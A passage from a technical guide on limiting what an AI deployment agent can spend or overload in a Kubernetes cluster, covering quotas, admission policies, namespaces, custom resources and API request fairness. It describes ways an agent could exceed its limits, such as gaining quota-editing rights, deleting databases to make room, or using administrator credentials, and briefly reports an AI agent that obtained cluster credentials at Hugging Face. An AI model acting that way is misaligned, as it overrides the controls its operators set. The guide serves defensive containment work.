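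The event on a pending pod reads "exceeded quota", followed by the name of the CapacityQuota. An agent could mistake this for a full namespace quota, but a full ResourceQuota would have prevented the pod's creation. Deleting other pods in agent-dev would free namespace quota but might not free a node.

CapacityQuota has several gaps of its own:

- It restricts only the autoscaler, so someone who adds nodes by hand can exceed it.
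- It can overshoot by a small margin.
- GKE doesn't enforce one with an invalid configuration, so the administrator should check that its status says "Valid".
- It can't select nodes by the machine-type label. The administrator has to define a custom class of nodes for that machine type and cap the class.

Lowering a node pool's maximum size doesn't stop spending on nodes the agent has already added. If the agent has grown a pool to 12 nodes and the administrator reduces the maximum to 4, GKE adds no more nodes, but it keeps the 12 until they become underutilized and it can safely drain them. One-pod-per-node rules prevent that, so the administrator has to scale down the Deployment or resize the pool by hand.

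All these limits apply to machines rather than namespaces. If a GPU pool allows four nodes and the agent's pods occupy all four, the bill stays within budget but a team that needs the GPUs has to wait. A separate pool for agents, with its own taint and a low maximum node count, prevents this. The agents' pods need a toleration for that taint and a node selector for the pool, and the admission rule should require the selector.

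### Pods that may not trigger new nodes

A low priority class can let an agent run pods on existing nodes without letting it add new ones. Cluster Autoscaler does not add nodes for waiting pods with a priority below -10, and it may remove nodes that run only such pods. A priority of exactly -10 would still trigger new nodes. GKE applies the same cutoff. The class agent-low has a value of -100, so it falls below the cutoff. If the agent's 20 web pods use that class in a cluster where six nodes have room, six pods start, the other 14 wait, and the autoscaler adds no nodes for them.

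The low-priority class doesn't keep a pod off an expensive node that is already running, so it doesn't replace the taint. It works only if the agent can't choose another class, which requires a priority-scoped quota or an admission rule. Karpenter's NodePool settings include no such priority cutoff, so its users should rely on Karpenter's limits unless a test shows that low priority has the same effect there.

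Giving an agent's pods high priority can shift their cost to other teams. Cluster Autoscaler doesn't add a node for a pod that is waiting for lower-priority pods to be evicted. But if the replacements for the evicted pods don't fit on the existing nodes, the autoscaler adds nodes for them. In a cost report by namespace, the cost of that added capacity then appears under the other teams, even though the agent's pods took the capacity they were using.

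### Queues with a quota for each machine type

Kueue is a Kubernetes project that holds batch jobs in a queue until there is quota for them. An administrator groups nodes into "resource flavors", for example ordinary and GPU machines, and gives a queue a separate quota for each. A ResourceQuota can limit agent-dev to 8 CPUs in total, whereas Kueue can limit a queue to 8 CPUs on ordinary machines and none on GPU machines. That limit also applies to a small pod that requests no GPU but is set to run on a GPU node.

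Kueue also counts devices. Its *Dynamic Resource Allocation* describes a queue whose quota of 8 for "example.com/gpu" allows up to eight devices at the same time. If a pod requests a DRA device by its extended name, Kueue counts it once rather than twice. The feature requires Kubernetes v1.34 or later. An administrator can exclude a device class from the quota, so the exclusion list needs the same care as the list of names in a ResourceQuota.

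Kueue suits an agent that runs tests and training jobs better than one that maintains services, because jobs can wait in a queue and web servers usually can't. By default, it doesn't manage workloads without a label naming a queue, so an admission rule should require that label in agent-dev. Kueue counts the resources pods request against quota, not the nodes they occupy. Twenty pods that each request 250m of CPU and can't share a node use 5 CPUs of the quota for ordinary machines, even though they occupy twenty nodes, so the pool maximum is still what limits the bill.

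### Disks

Storage has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the price of a disk depends partly on a class named in the manifest. A pod gets lasting storage through a PersistentVolumeClaim, a request for a disk of a certain size and StorageClass. The class might stand for cheap or fast disks. The quota in agent-dev doesn't limit storage, so a single claim could request any size the provider offers.

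The administrator can add lines for these costs to the existing quota:

```yaml
    requests.storage: 200Gi
    persistentvolumeclaims: "4"
    gold.storageclass.storage.k8s.io/requests.storage: "0"
    services.loadbalancers: "1"
```

The agent can now have up to four disks with 200Gi in total, none of them from the class "gold". Unlike with devices, a quota can limit total storage across all classes, so if someone later creates a class called "platinum", the agent can use at most 200Gi of it.

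A cap on the number of claims is useful because disks can remain after the pods that used them are gone. A StatefulSet is similar to a Deployment but can give each replica its own disk. Suppose the agent sets up a database with 20 replicas and 100Gi each, then notices the mistake and scales it down to one. By default, Kubernetes keeps the other 19 claims in case the replicas return, so the bill still includes 1,900Gi of unused disk. With the quota above, the API server would have refused the third claim because the first two use up the 200Gi.

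A disk can also become more expensive without growing. A VolumeAttributesClass names a set of adjustable properties, such as a disk's speed, and a user can switch an existing claim to another class. An agent asked to fix a slow database may well choose the fastest one. The size and the StorageClass stay the same, so none of the storage lines above would notice the change. Kubernetes v1.36 has a stable quota scope for this:

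```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: no-fast-disks
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard:
    persistentvolumeclaims: "0"
  scopeSelector:
    matchExpressions:
    - scopeName: VolumeAttributesClass
      operator: In
      values: [fast]
```

The scope checks the class the claim requests, the class the disk currently has and the target of any change in progress. A claim changing from "fast" to "standard" therefore counts as fast until the change is complete. As with devices, the quota bans only the classes it names.

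Pods also use the node's disk for temporary files and container logs. A quota can cap this "ephemeral storage", but it ignores pods that declare none, so the administrator should add a default to the LimitRange. A pod that writes too many logs may be evicted.

### Load balancers

A Service gives a group of pods a stable network address. If its type is LoadBalancer, the cloud provider typically sets up a load balancer for it and charges for that separately. An agent exposing ten small test services this way could create ten load balancers. The "services.loadbalancers" line in the quota above allows only one.

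That line counts all load balancers alike, though one may cost much more than another, depending on the load balancer class a Service names and the provider options set through annotations. ResourceQuota has no separate line for each class, so restricting the choice takes an admission rule. The load balancer line also counts only Services, and on many providers an Ingress, an object that routes web traffic to several Services, creates a load balancer as well. The administrator can cap Ingresses with "count/ingresses.networking.k8s.io", or set up one shared Ingress for the agent's services.

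## An agent that can create namespaces: objects outside the quota

Every quota line described so far applies within a single namespace. Suppose the developers want a separate test environment for each proposed change, so the administrator gives the agent the right to create namespaces. A new namespace has no quota or LimitRange unless something adds them. If the agent repeats its mistake with the fifty workers in a new namespace, all fifty pods pass admission and request a total of 25 CPUs. Across ten such namespaces, they would request 250 CPUs, and only the size of the cluster and its autoscaler's limits would restrict how many pods could run.

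Copying the quota of agent-dev into each new namespace helps less than it seems to. Ten copies allow 80 CPUs and 160Gi of memory in requests, 160 CPUs and 320Gi in limits, and 200 pods, all in addition to what agent-dev allows. "A tenant that can create namespaces can create budget", as Stakater's *Multi-Tenant Kubernetes Architecture* puts it. (A tenant is a user or team that shares a cluster with others; Stakater sells software for managing tenants.)

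The agent also needs rights inside the namespaces it creates, because creating a namespace doesn't grant any. Adding a RoleBinding to each test namespace is safer than binding the agent's deployment role across the whole cluster. The cluster-wide binding is quicker, but with it the agent could deploy in every other team's namespace and use up their quotas. Kubernetes (2021) lists role bindings, network policies and quotas as required in every tenant's namespace.

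### What cluster-scoped objects can change

No ResourceQuota counts namespaces, because they are cluster-scoped. Write access to these cluster-scoped objects could weaken the limits on an agent:

| Object | What write access could change |
|---|---|
| Namespace | A new one adds room outside existing quotas. Deleting one also deletes its quota. New labels can change which policies apply to it. |
| Node | Without its taint, a GPU node accepts ordinary pods. |
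| PersistentVolume | A volume can expose a node's own files to a pod. Storage quotas count claims, not volumes. |
| PriorityClass | A quota that bans high classes by name doesn't cover a new one. A new default class affects every later pod that names none. |
| ClusterRole, ClusterRoleBinding | A new role or binding could include the right to edit quotas. |
| CustomResourceDefinition | A new kind of object has no cap until someone adds one. Deleting a definition deletes all objects of that kind. |
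| Admission webhook or policy | A changed webhook could rewrite the sizes in new pods. A deleted policy no longer rejects anything. |

A deployment agent rarely needs any of these rights. For example, it can request storage through a PersistentVolumeClaim and let the cluster's storage software create the volume. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends this division because a `hostPath` volume gives a pod access to its node's file system, including credentials that system services keep there.

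The same guide warns about permissions that look narrower than they are:

- "get" on "nodes/proxy" sounds read-only, but it gives access to the kubelet's own interface, which can run commands in every pod on the node. Those commands bypass admission control and the audit log.
- "patch" on a namespace lets the agent change its labels, even if the permission comes from a Role in that namespace. Administrators use these labels to decide where security and network policies apply.
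- A wildcard covers every kind of object that exists now and every kind that someone adds later.
- "escalate" and "bind" switch off a protection in RBAC, which otherwise stops an account from granting rights it doesn't have. "impersonate" lets an account act as another one.

### Keeping the quota out of the agent's reach

The agent's Role leaves out every verb that changes quotas, so that the agent can't raise its own cap. But RBAC has no deny rules, so a colleague who binds a broader role to the agent during an emergency also gives it any quota rights in that role. The agent could also gain those rights by running a pod under a more powerful ServiceAccount in its namespace.

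A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can supply the missing deny rule. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the feature has been stable since v1.30. A policy contains conditions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), and a second object, the binding, puts the policy into effect. This example prevents ServiceAccounts outside kube-system from changing quotas or LimitRanges anywhere in the cluster:

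```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-limits
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources: ["resourcequotas", "limitranges"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: service-accounts
    expression: "'system:serviceaccounts' in request.userInfo.groups"
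  - name: outside-kube-system
    expression: "!('system:serviceaccounts:kube-system' in request.userInfo.groups)"
  validations:
  - expression: "false"
    message: "Only administrators may change quotas and LimitRanges."
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protect-limits
spec:
  policyName: protect-limits
  validationActions: [Deny]
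```

The API server applies the policy only if both match conditions are true. The expression under "validations" is always false, so the server then rejects the request. A constant works for all three operations, whereas an expression that reads the submitted object would fail on deletions, which don't include one. The policy also covers creation because a new quota can allow a priority class that the cluster denies by default.

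The rule exempts accounts in kube-system because Kubernetes' own controllers commonly use them. One of these controllers empties a namespace after someone deletes it. Without the exception, it couldn't remove the quota, and the deletion would never finish. The quota controller doesn't need the exception to update usage figures, because they are in the quota's "status" subresource, which the rule doesn't cover. If Argo CD or another tool manages the quotas, its account needs an exception too.

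The policy doesn't match an agent that uses a person's credentials, so the agent should have its own ServiceAccount. The policy also doesn't stop an agent from deleting a whole namespace, including its quota, so the agent's ClusterRole should allow "delete" only for test namespaces, which the administrator can list by name.

An administrator can test the policy before enforcing it by setting "validationActions: [Warn, Audit]". The API server then allows requests that violate the policy, but warns the sender and records the violation in the audit log. Running it this way for a few days would reveal any legitimate tool that changes quotas.

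#### Protecting the policy

The policy is itself an object in the cluster, so an account with enough rights can delete it or its binding. A second policy of the same type can't prevent this, because the API server doesn't apply such policies to admission objects. If it did, a faulty policy could block its own correction.

As a remedy, the API server can load policies from files on its own disk, a feature introduced in alpha in Kubernetes v1.36 and moved to beta in v1.37. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, nobody can see or change these policies through the API, and they take effect before the server accepts its first request. If one of them blocks something it shouldn't, an administrator corrects the file.

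The example above could move to disk with few changes. The feature doesn't support parameters, but the example uses none, and its two objects would only need names ending in ".static.k8s.io". Another option is to keep ordinary policies in the cluster and protect them with one policy on disk that rejects changes to admission objects that carry a certain label. Kubernetes has published two versions of that policy. The one in its announcement covers four kinds of admission object. The one in the reference documentation is better to copy because it covers six, including mutating policies and their bindings.

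A cluster with several API servers needs the same policy files on each server's disk, because the servers don't synchronize them. An invalid file prevents a server from starting, but a running server keeps the last valid version. Customers of managed clusters usually can't put files on the API server's disk, so they depend on their provider to offer the feature.

In July 2026 an AI agent obtained cluster credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached several of its internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Namespace quotas do not limit an administrator, so they would not limit an agent with administrator credentials.

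### Limiting the total across namespaces

An agent without such rights may still need several namespaces. The remedies differ in how much the namespaces can use together. In this comparison the agent wants ten test namespaces, and every quota mentioned is 8 CPUs of requests:

| Remedy | CPU requests that the test namespaces can reach |
|---|---|
| The agent can't create namespaces | none, unless someone prepares namespaces for it |
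| A generated quota in each new namespace | 80 |
| The same, with at most three namespaces per user | 24 |
| One quota across all the agent's namespaces | 8 |
| A virtual cluster inside one namespace with a quota | 8 |
| A separate cluster | as much as its nodes offer |

The simplest of these is to withhold the right to create namespaces. The administrator prepares, say, four namespaces called agent-test-1 to agent-test-4, each with a quota of 2 CPUs, which is enough for the three-pod web service and a small database. Pods across the four namespaces can then request at most 8 CPUs in total. The agent has to wait when all four are in use, and objects left over from one test may still be there when the next one starts. A test also can't use spare capacity from another test's namespace.

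If the agent must start each test with an empty namespace, it can have the right to create and delete these four and no others. RBAC can't restrict creation by name, but a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can read the name in the submitted object. For requests from the agent's account to create a namespace, the rule is:

```yaml
validations:
- expression: >-
    object.metadata.name in
    ['agent-test-1', 'agent-test-2', 'agent-test-3', 'agent-test-4']
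```

Namespace names are unique within a cluster, so the agent can never have more than four test namespaces. The list is necessary because a CEL expression cannot count existing namespaces. Something still has to add a quota to each namespace the agent creates.

#### A quota in every new namespace

OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, has a built-in template for new namespaces, which it calls projects, and an administrator can add other objects to that template. Red Hat's *Customizing OpenShift project creation* (2020) adds size limits, so that containers in every new project have a maximum of 1 CPU and 1GiB of memory and a default request of 0.5 CPU and 500MiB. An administrator can also add a ResourceQuota and the RoleBinding the agent needs.

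According to Red Hat's *Configuring project creation*, the template applies to projects that users request through a dedicated endpoint, which service accounts can also use. An agent on OpenShift should therefore be allowed to request projects but not to create namespace objects directly. Changing the template affects only new projects, so the administrator has to update existing ones separately.

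On other clusters, a controller or a policy engine can watch for new namespaces and add the quota. Each new namespace still has no quota for a short time, or for much longer if the controller has crashed. Pods that start in the meantime keep running after the quota is added.

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can close that gap by refusing pods until the quota exists. Policies can take parameters from another object, and if the binding doesn't specify a namespace, the API server looks for that object in the namespace of the request. The policy here would apply to the creation of pods and name ResourceQuota as its parameter kind, with this condition:

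```yaml
validations:
- expression: >-
    has(params.status) && has(params.status.hard) &&
    'requests.cpu' in params.status.hard
```

The binding identifies the quota and the namespaces:

```yaml
spec:
  policyName: require-agent-quota
  validationActions: [Deny]
  paramRef:
    name: agent-quota
    parameterNotFoundAction: Deny
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchExpressions:
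      - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
        operator: In
        values: [agent-test-1, agent-test-2, agent-test-3, agent-test-4]
```

The API server refuses every pod in a test namespace that has no quota called agent-quota, provided the policy's failurePolicy is "Fail". The condition checks the quota's status because the quota takes effect only once its controller has copied the caps into that field. If the agent submits a Deployment before then, the Deployment recovers because its controller keeps retrying. The documentation's examples take their parameters from ConfigMaps and custom resources, so an administrator should test a ResourceQuota in this role before relying on it.

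A generated quota limits the resources in each namespace but not the number of namespaces. Red Hat's *Managing Projects* describes an admission plug-in that let OpenShift 3 limit the number too. On OpenShift Dedicated, the hosted version, the administrator used a label to set a user's limit between 0 and 100 projects, and Red Hat set the default to unlimited. With a limit of three projects and a generated quota of 8 CPUs in each, an agent could get up to 24 CPUs in total.

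OpenShift 4 dropped that feature. A request filed with Red Hat asked the company to bring it back, with different limits for different groups of users, but the copy in Red Hat's *Limit number of self-provisioned projects per user via CR* has the status "Obsolete". Administrators should check whether their release has a replacement. They can also turn off self-service entirely, an option that OKD's *Configuring project creation* describes. (OKD is the community edition of OpenShift.)

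#### One quota for several namespaces

OpenShift can also apply one quota to a group of projects, through an object called ClusterResourceQuota. OKD describes how it adds up usage in all the selected projects and compares the sum with the caps. The administrator selects the projects by label or by an annotation that records who requested them. For an agent whose account is called deployer, in a namespace called agent-home, the object could be:

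```yaml
apiVersion: quota.openshift.io/v1
kind: ClusterResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: agent-total
spec:
  quota:
    hard:
      requests.cpu: "8"
      requests.memory: 16Gi
      limits.cpu: "16"
      limits.memory: 32Gi
      pods: "20"
  selector:
    annotations:
      openshift.io/requester: system:serviceaccount:agent-home:deployer
```

However many projects the agent creates, their pods can now request at most 8 CPUs in total. A single test could take all 8, so each project also needs its own smaller quota.

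The shared total can confuse the agent. If nine tests have used it up, the API server refuses the first pod in the tenth project, even though that project's own quota shows no usage. In OpenShift, the agent can see the shared figures from inside a project if it has permission to read the AppliedClusterResourceQuota object.

ClusterResourceQuota has three documented weaknesses:

- The annotation covers only projects that the agent requests through the project endpoint. A selector based on labels has a similar problem if the agent can edit the labels.
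- The quota has no effect in highly privileged projects such as "default" and "kube-system", where the agent shouldn't have any rights.
- Every pod admission has to lock the shared total. OKD advises against selecting more than 100 active projects, because the API server can become much slower to respond in all of them.

Kubernetes has no built-in quota that spans namespaces, but its *Multi-tenancy* page notes that some namespace management tools let groups of namespaces share one. In Stakater's *Namespace-Based Multi-Tenancy*, the quota belongs to the tenant and covers all its namespaces, while LimitRanges control the size of individual objects. An agent set up as a tenant with a quota of 8 CPUs would be limited to 8 in total, however many namespaces it created.

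Such a tool is one more program that has to work correctly for the limit to hold. Before relying on it, an administrator should find out whether the cluster accepts or refuses new pods when the tool is down. Tenants also still share cluster-scoped objects, such as custom resource definitions. A cluster can have only one version of each definition for everybody, and Stakater points to these definitions as a clear sign that a tenant may need its own cluster.

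#### A virtual or separate cluster

A virtual cluster gives the agent its own API server inside an existing cluster. Ye (2022), who maintains an open-source Kubernetes project, explains that a controller copies objects from the tenant's API server to the existing cluster, and that the tenant usually can't reach the existing cluster's API servers. The agent could administer the virtual cluster and create namespaces, roles and custom resource definitions there without affecting anyone else's.

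The pods still run on the host cluster's nodes, as Stakater's *Kubernetes Multi-Tenancy* points out. If the controller places all the virtual cluster's pods in one host namespace, an ordinary ResourceQuota there caps their total, and the agent can't change it because it has no account on the host. The limits on node pools and priority classes must also be set on the host. The main drawback is that every virtual cluster needs its own control plane, which uses more resources than a namespace does. An agent may also struggle to diagnose a refusal caused by a quota it can't see.

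A separate real cluster gives the strongest isolation. Even with full administrator rights, the agent can't displace other teams' pods, because there are none. Those rights also let it change quotas inside the cluster, so spending has to be limited from outside, for example by the maximum size of the node pools or the cloud account's quotas. The agent must not hold cloud credentials that can raise these limits. The organization also has another cluster to pay for, upgrade and monitor, which is hard to justify for a few short tests but reasonable for an agent that has to test cluster-wide software.

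Four fixed namespaces are probably enough for the agent in this example on plain Kubernetes. On OpenShift, a shared quota is more flexible and takes little extra work.

### Custom resources that create cloud services

An agent can spend money without creating a pod or a namespace. A CustomResourceDefinition adds a new kind of object to the cluster, and a controller then acts on objects of that kind. Some controllers create services outside the cluster, such as databases, by calling the cloud provider with their own credentials. Suppose the platform team has set this up for a kind called Database. The agent needs only the right to create this object in agent-dev:

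```yaml
apiVersion: example.com/v1
kind: Database
metadata:
  name: orders
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  instanceClass: small
  storageGiB: 50
```

The database runs on the provider's machines, so it doesn't count toward the quota's CPU, memory or storage limits. ResourceQuota can count custom resources, and the line `count/databases.example.com: "10"` limits the agent to ten databases, but it can't limit their size. If the smallest database costs \$0.20 an hour and the largest \$20 (assumed prices), ten cost between \$2 and \$200 an hour, or \$124 to \$12,400 over a 62-hour weekend. The quota shows 10 of 10 used whatever their size.

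An admission policy can limit the size of each one:

```yaml
validations:
- expression: "object.spec.instanceClass in ['small', 'medium']"
- expression: "object.spec.storageGiB <= 100"
```

The policy has to cover updates as well as creation, because otherwise the agent could enlarge an existing database without changing the count. With both controls, the ten databases can have at most 1,000GiB of storage between them. If a manifest leaves out "storageGiB" and the definition supplies no default, the expression produces an error, and the API server rejects the request when failurePolicy is "Fail".

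The administrator could also keep the maximum size in a ConfigMap and use it as the policy's parameter, which allows a different maximum in each namespace. But deployment agents often have permission to edit ConfigMaps in their own namespace, so the binding should take the parameter from a namespace that the agent cannot write to.

Some fields add costs that aren't obvious. A Database might have a "replicas" field, or name a predefined package that includes several servers and daily backups, so whoever writes the policy has to know which fields the controller turns into paid services. Restricting the controller's cloud credentials adds a second limit that doesn't depend on this knowledge. For example, if the credentials don't allow the largest machines, the controller can't create one even when the policy mistakenly permits the request.

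An agent that has reached its cap of ten databases may also delete the object for one that looks unused to make room for another, and the controller may then delete the real database and its data. Quotas don't limit deletion, so the Role should omit the "delete" verb for this kind and a person should decide which databases to remove.

Other controllers run the database as pods in the cluster, and these pods count against the quota of the namespace they run in. If the controller puts them all in its own namespace, the agent's databases use up that namespace's quota instead of the one in agent-dev. The Kubernetes guide to multi-tenancy recommends that such controllers support creating resources in the tenants' namespaces and give their pods requests and limits.

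Object-count quotas may not work for kinds served through API aggregation, in which the main API server forwards requests to a separate extension server. The control plane doesn't enforce quotas on these objects and leaves the extension server to do so where appropriate. The command "kubectl get apiservices" shows which APIs come from an extension server. The agent's Role should not include "create" for those kinds until the administrator has confirmed in a test namespace that the extension server enforces a limit.

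## The OpenAI outage of December 2024: load on the control plane

All the namespaces in a cluster share one control plane, and software that uses very little CPU or memory can still overload it with requests. This happened at OpenAI on 11 December 2024. The company's postmortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), traces an outage of more than four hours to a new telemetry service, which collects measurements about running systems. An ordinary software rollout caused the outage, not an AI agent, but an agent that installs software could cause the same kind of overload.

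### How the rollout overloaded the API servers

OpenAI deployed a new service to collect more detailed measurements of the control planes of its hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. The service's configuration made every node perform resource-intensive operations on the Kubernetes API, and the load from each operation grew with the size of the cluster. If the load per operation is proportional to the number of nodes $n$, the total load is proportional to $n^2$, so a cluster of 5,000 nodes would produce 10,000 times the load of a cluster of 50. OpenAI had tried the service in a staging cluster the day before and seen no problem, because only clusters above a certain size were affected.

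The API servers of most large clusters became overwhelmed. Programs that were already running could have continued without them, but they needed DNS, which turns a service's name into a network address, and DNS in these clusters depended on the API servers. Each node kept copies of recent DNS answers, so services could still find each other until the copies expired over the next 20 minutes. This delay hid the damage while the rollout continued. Once the copies had expired, the DNS servers received many more queries and put still more load on the control plane.

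| Time (PST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | OpenAI merges the change and the rollout pipeline starts |
| 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. | The pipeline applies the change to all clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers see the first minor problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:40 p.m. | The impact on customers peaks |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last cluster recovers |

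Engineers knew the cause within minutes, but the first cluster took another 80 minutes to recover. To remove the telemetry service they had to send a request to the API servers, which were too busy to handle it. They simultaneously worked on shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative API, and giving the API servers more resources, which together restored enough control to remove the service. Some clusters stayed degraded after that because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time.

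Among other changes, OpenAI planned slower rollouts with monitoring of both the control plane and the services, emergency access to the API servers, and DNS that depends less on those servers. Mauskop (2024) writes in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, from experience at the hosting company Render, that a couple of lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe. That assumes OpenAI's setup resembled Render's.

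### Load that CPU and memory figures don't show

Before the rollout, OpenAI checked the telemetry service's CPU and memory use in all clusters and adjusted its resource requests for each one, but didn't assess the load on the API servers. An administrator who relies on the quota in agent-dev would miss the same problem.

Suppose the agent deploys 20 monitoring pods there, each requesting 50m of CPU and 64Mi of memory. Every second, each pod asks the API server for a list of all pods in the cluster. If the cluster has 10,000 pods, the API server has to return 200,000 pod records a second, while the quota shows 1 of 8 CPUs used. A narrower Role for the monitoring pods' ServiceAccount, allowing them to list pods only in agent-dev, would reduce each reply to about 20 records.

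A ResourceQuota can limit how many objects the control plane stores, but not how many requests it answers. Reads and watches (open connections through which the server reports changes) skip admission, where quotas are enforced, and updates leave the number of objects unchanged. An agent that creates and deletes a ConfigMap every second sends 172,800 write requests a day, yet the namespace never holds more than one of these ConfigMaps at a time.

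### Caps on stored objects

An object-count quota caps the number of objects of one kind in a namespace. Its line in the ResourceQuota uses `count/` followed by the kind's plural name, as in `count/secrets`. For kinds outside the core API group, the group's name comes next, as in `count/jobs.batch`. The Kubernetes documentation recommends these quotas to protect the control plane's storage. It singles out Secrets, which hold passwords and keys, because they can be large and too many can prevent servers and controllers from starting.

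Because each object has a size limit, a quota on the number of objects also roughly caps the storage they use. According to Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits*, GKE allows at most 1.5 MiB per object and 6 GB for the database that holds the cluster's state, so about 4,000 objects of the maximum size would fill the database. With `count/configmaps: "50"`, the agent's ConfigMaps can take up at most 75 MiB. An agent that saves long logs in a ConfigMap should also stay well below the size limit, because the API server updates some objects before deleting them and may be unable to delete an object that the update makes too large.

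For pods, two similar lines count different things:

- `pods` counts only pods that have not yet succeeded or failed. The cap of 20 in agent-dev is of this type.
- `count/pods` counts every pod object in storage, including finished ones.

A finished pod no longer uses CPU or memory on a node, but its record stays in the control plane's storage until something deletes it.

### A job that runs every minute

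Suppose a developer asks the agent to check a queue every minute and keep the results for later diagnosis. The agent writes a CronJob, an object that creates a Job on a schedule. Each Job runs a pod until its task is complete.

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: CronJob
metadata:
  name: queue-check
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  schedule: "* * * * *"
  successfulJobsHistoryLimit: 100000
  jobTemplate:
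    spec:
      template:
        spec:
          restartPolicy: Never
          containers:
          - name: check
            image: registry.example/check:v1
            resources:
              requests: {cpu: 50m, memory: 64Mi}
              limits: {cpu: 100m, memory: 128Mi}
```

Five asterisks mean every minute. If each check takes 20 seconds, at most one of these pods runs at a time, so the `pods` line shows one or none of them. But a day has 1,440 minutes, and every run leaves a finished pod and a finished Job:

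| After | Running pods | Finished pods | Finished Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 or 1 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| 7 days | 0 or 1 | 10,080 | 10,080 |
| 30 days | 0 or 1 | about 12,500 | 43,200 |

The number of finished pods stops increasing on the ninth day because of a clean-up program in the control plane. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* explains that the program deletes finished pods when their number exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is 12,500, according to a feature request filed with Red Hat. The table assumes that no other namespace has finished pods. Because the threshold applies to the whole cluster, the agent's pods could also cause the program to delete finished pods that another team still needs for diagnosis. The program doesn't delete Jobs, so those keep accumulating.

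Some providers set a lower threshold. Huawei Cloud's *Terminated Pods to Be Reclaimed* gives a default of 1,000, which this CronJob would reach in under 17 hours. According to the page, too many finished pods slow down list queries and can overload the cluster. Storage is probably the smaller problem, since 12,500 pods take up 125 MB at an assumed 10 KB each. But every unfiltered list of pods in agent-dev now returns thousands of finished ones, and an agent that requests one may fill much of its model's context with them.

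The line "successfulJobsHistoryLimit: 100000" causes the build-up. Without it, the control plane would keep only the last three successful Jobs and the last failed one, according to Kubernetes' *CronJob* documentation. A Job that the agent creates directly has no such limit. Kubernetes doesn't remove finished Jobs automatically by default, according to the tutorial site Baeldung, so an agent that starts a new Job for every test run gradually builds up the same backlog.

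TechTarget's *Configure Kubernetes garbage collection to get rid of waste* recommends setting "ttlSecondsAfterFinished" on Jobs, which makes the control plane delete each Job a set time after it finishes. With a value of 1,800 seconds, about 30 finished queue checks exist at any time. If the developer needs older results, the agent should send them to a logging system.

The administrator can add object-count lines to the quota in case the agent forgets:

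```yaml
    count/jobs.batch: "50"
    count/cronjobs.batch: "5"
    count/pods: "100"
```

The cap on Jobs should be the tighter one. If the quota capped only `count/pods`, the finished checks would fill it in less than two hours, and the API server would then refuse a replacement pod for the web service. With the cap on Jobs, the queue check stops after 50 runs, and the web service still has room. Clean-up is still necessary, because the check doesn't resume until someone or the control plane deletes old Jobs.

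By default, a CronJob starts a new Job even if the previous one is still running, so runs that take longer than a minute overlap. If every check hangs, 20 of them fill the `pods` cap after 20 minutes. Setting `concurrencyPolicy: Forbid` prevents the overlap within one CronJob, but two CronJobs can still run at the same time.

#### Default quotas on Google Kubernetes Engine

GKE applies its own ResourceQuota to every namespace in clusters with fewer than 100 nodes, to protect the control plane from bugs in applications. Customers can't remove it. Google Cloud doesn't publish the individual caps, which GKE adjusts in proportion to the number of nodes, but an administrator can read them with this command:

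```text
kubectl get resourcequota gke-resource-quotas -o yaml --namespace=agent-dev
```

When a cluster grows beyond 100 nodes, GKE removes its quota from every namespace. An agent could cause this by accident. If the cluster has 85 nodes and the agent deploys 20 web pods that can't share a node, the autoscaler may grow it to 105 nodes. Object-count limits set by the administrator stay in place, so it is safer to set them from the start.

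### How the API server divides its capacity

A cap on Jobs limits how many records the queue check leaves behind, but not how many requests it causes. Even with the default history limit, the control plane creates and deletes about 1,440 Jobs and pods a day. API Priority and Fairness, stable since v1.29 and on by default, limits how many requests the API server handles at once. Its priority levels apply to requests and are unrelated to PriorityClass.

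Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* describes how the server handles a request:

1. It compares the request with a list of FlowSchemas, rules that look at the sender and the requested action. It starts with the lowest "matchingPrecedence" number, and the first match assigns the request to a priority level.
2. Each level has a number of seats, and a simple request occupies one. A request for a long list occupies more, in proportion to the number of objects the server expects to return.
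3. If the level has enough free seats, the server handles the request immediately.
4. If not, the server either puts the request in a queue or rejects it with status 429, "Too Many Requests", depending on the level's settings. It also rejects requests when a queue is full or they have waited too long.

The default configuration has separate priority levels for nodes' health reports, other requests from nodes, the election of lead controllers, other requests from built-in controllers, ServiceAccounts, and everything else. A flood of requests from one pod therefore can't stop the built-in controllers from working. An agent with its own ServiceAccount normally shares the level "workload-low" with the controllers that other teams run in pods. Requests made with an ordinary user's credentials usually go into "global-default". Requests from the group "system:masters" are exempt from these limits,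 which is another reason not to give an agent administrator credentials.

Within a level, the server divides requests into flows, for example one for each user, and tries to treat the flows equally. It assigns each flow a small set of queues, called a hand. A quiet flow gets stuck only if busy flows congest every queue in its hand. With $Q$ queues and hands of $h$ queues, the probability that one busy flow has the same hand as a given quiet flow is

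$$\frac{1}{\binom{Q}{h}}$$

With 128 queues and hands of eight, the probability that one busy flow blocks a given quiet one is about $7 \times 10^{-13}$. The protection weakens as the number of busy flows grows. According to the Kubernetes documentation, 16 busy flows would block a given quiet one with a probability of 2.7%, or 36% if the level has only 64 queues. An organization that runs many agents should therefore give them their own priority level, separate from other teams' controllers.

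### A small share for the agent

The administrator can create a priority level for agents and a FlowSchema that directs their requests to it. This example covers the agent's account, called deployer, and all ServiceAccounts in agent-dev, because the pods that the agent deploys can also send requests:

```yaml
apiVersion: flowcontrol.apiserver.k8s.io/v1
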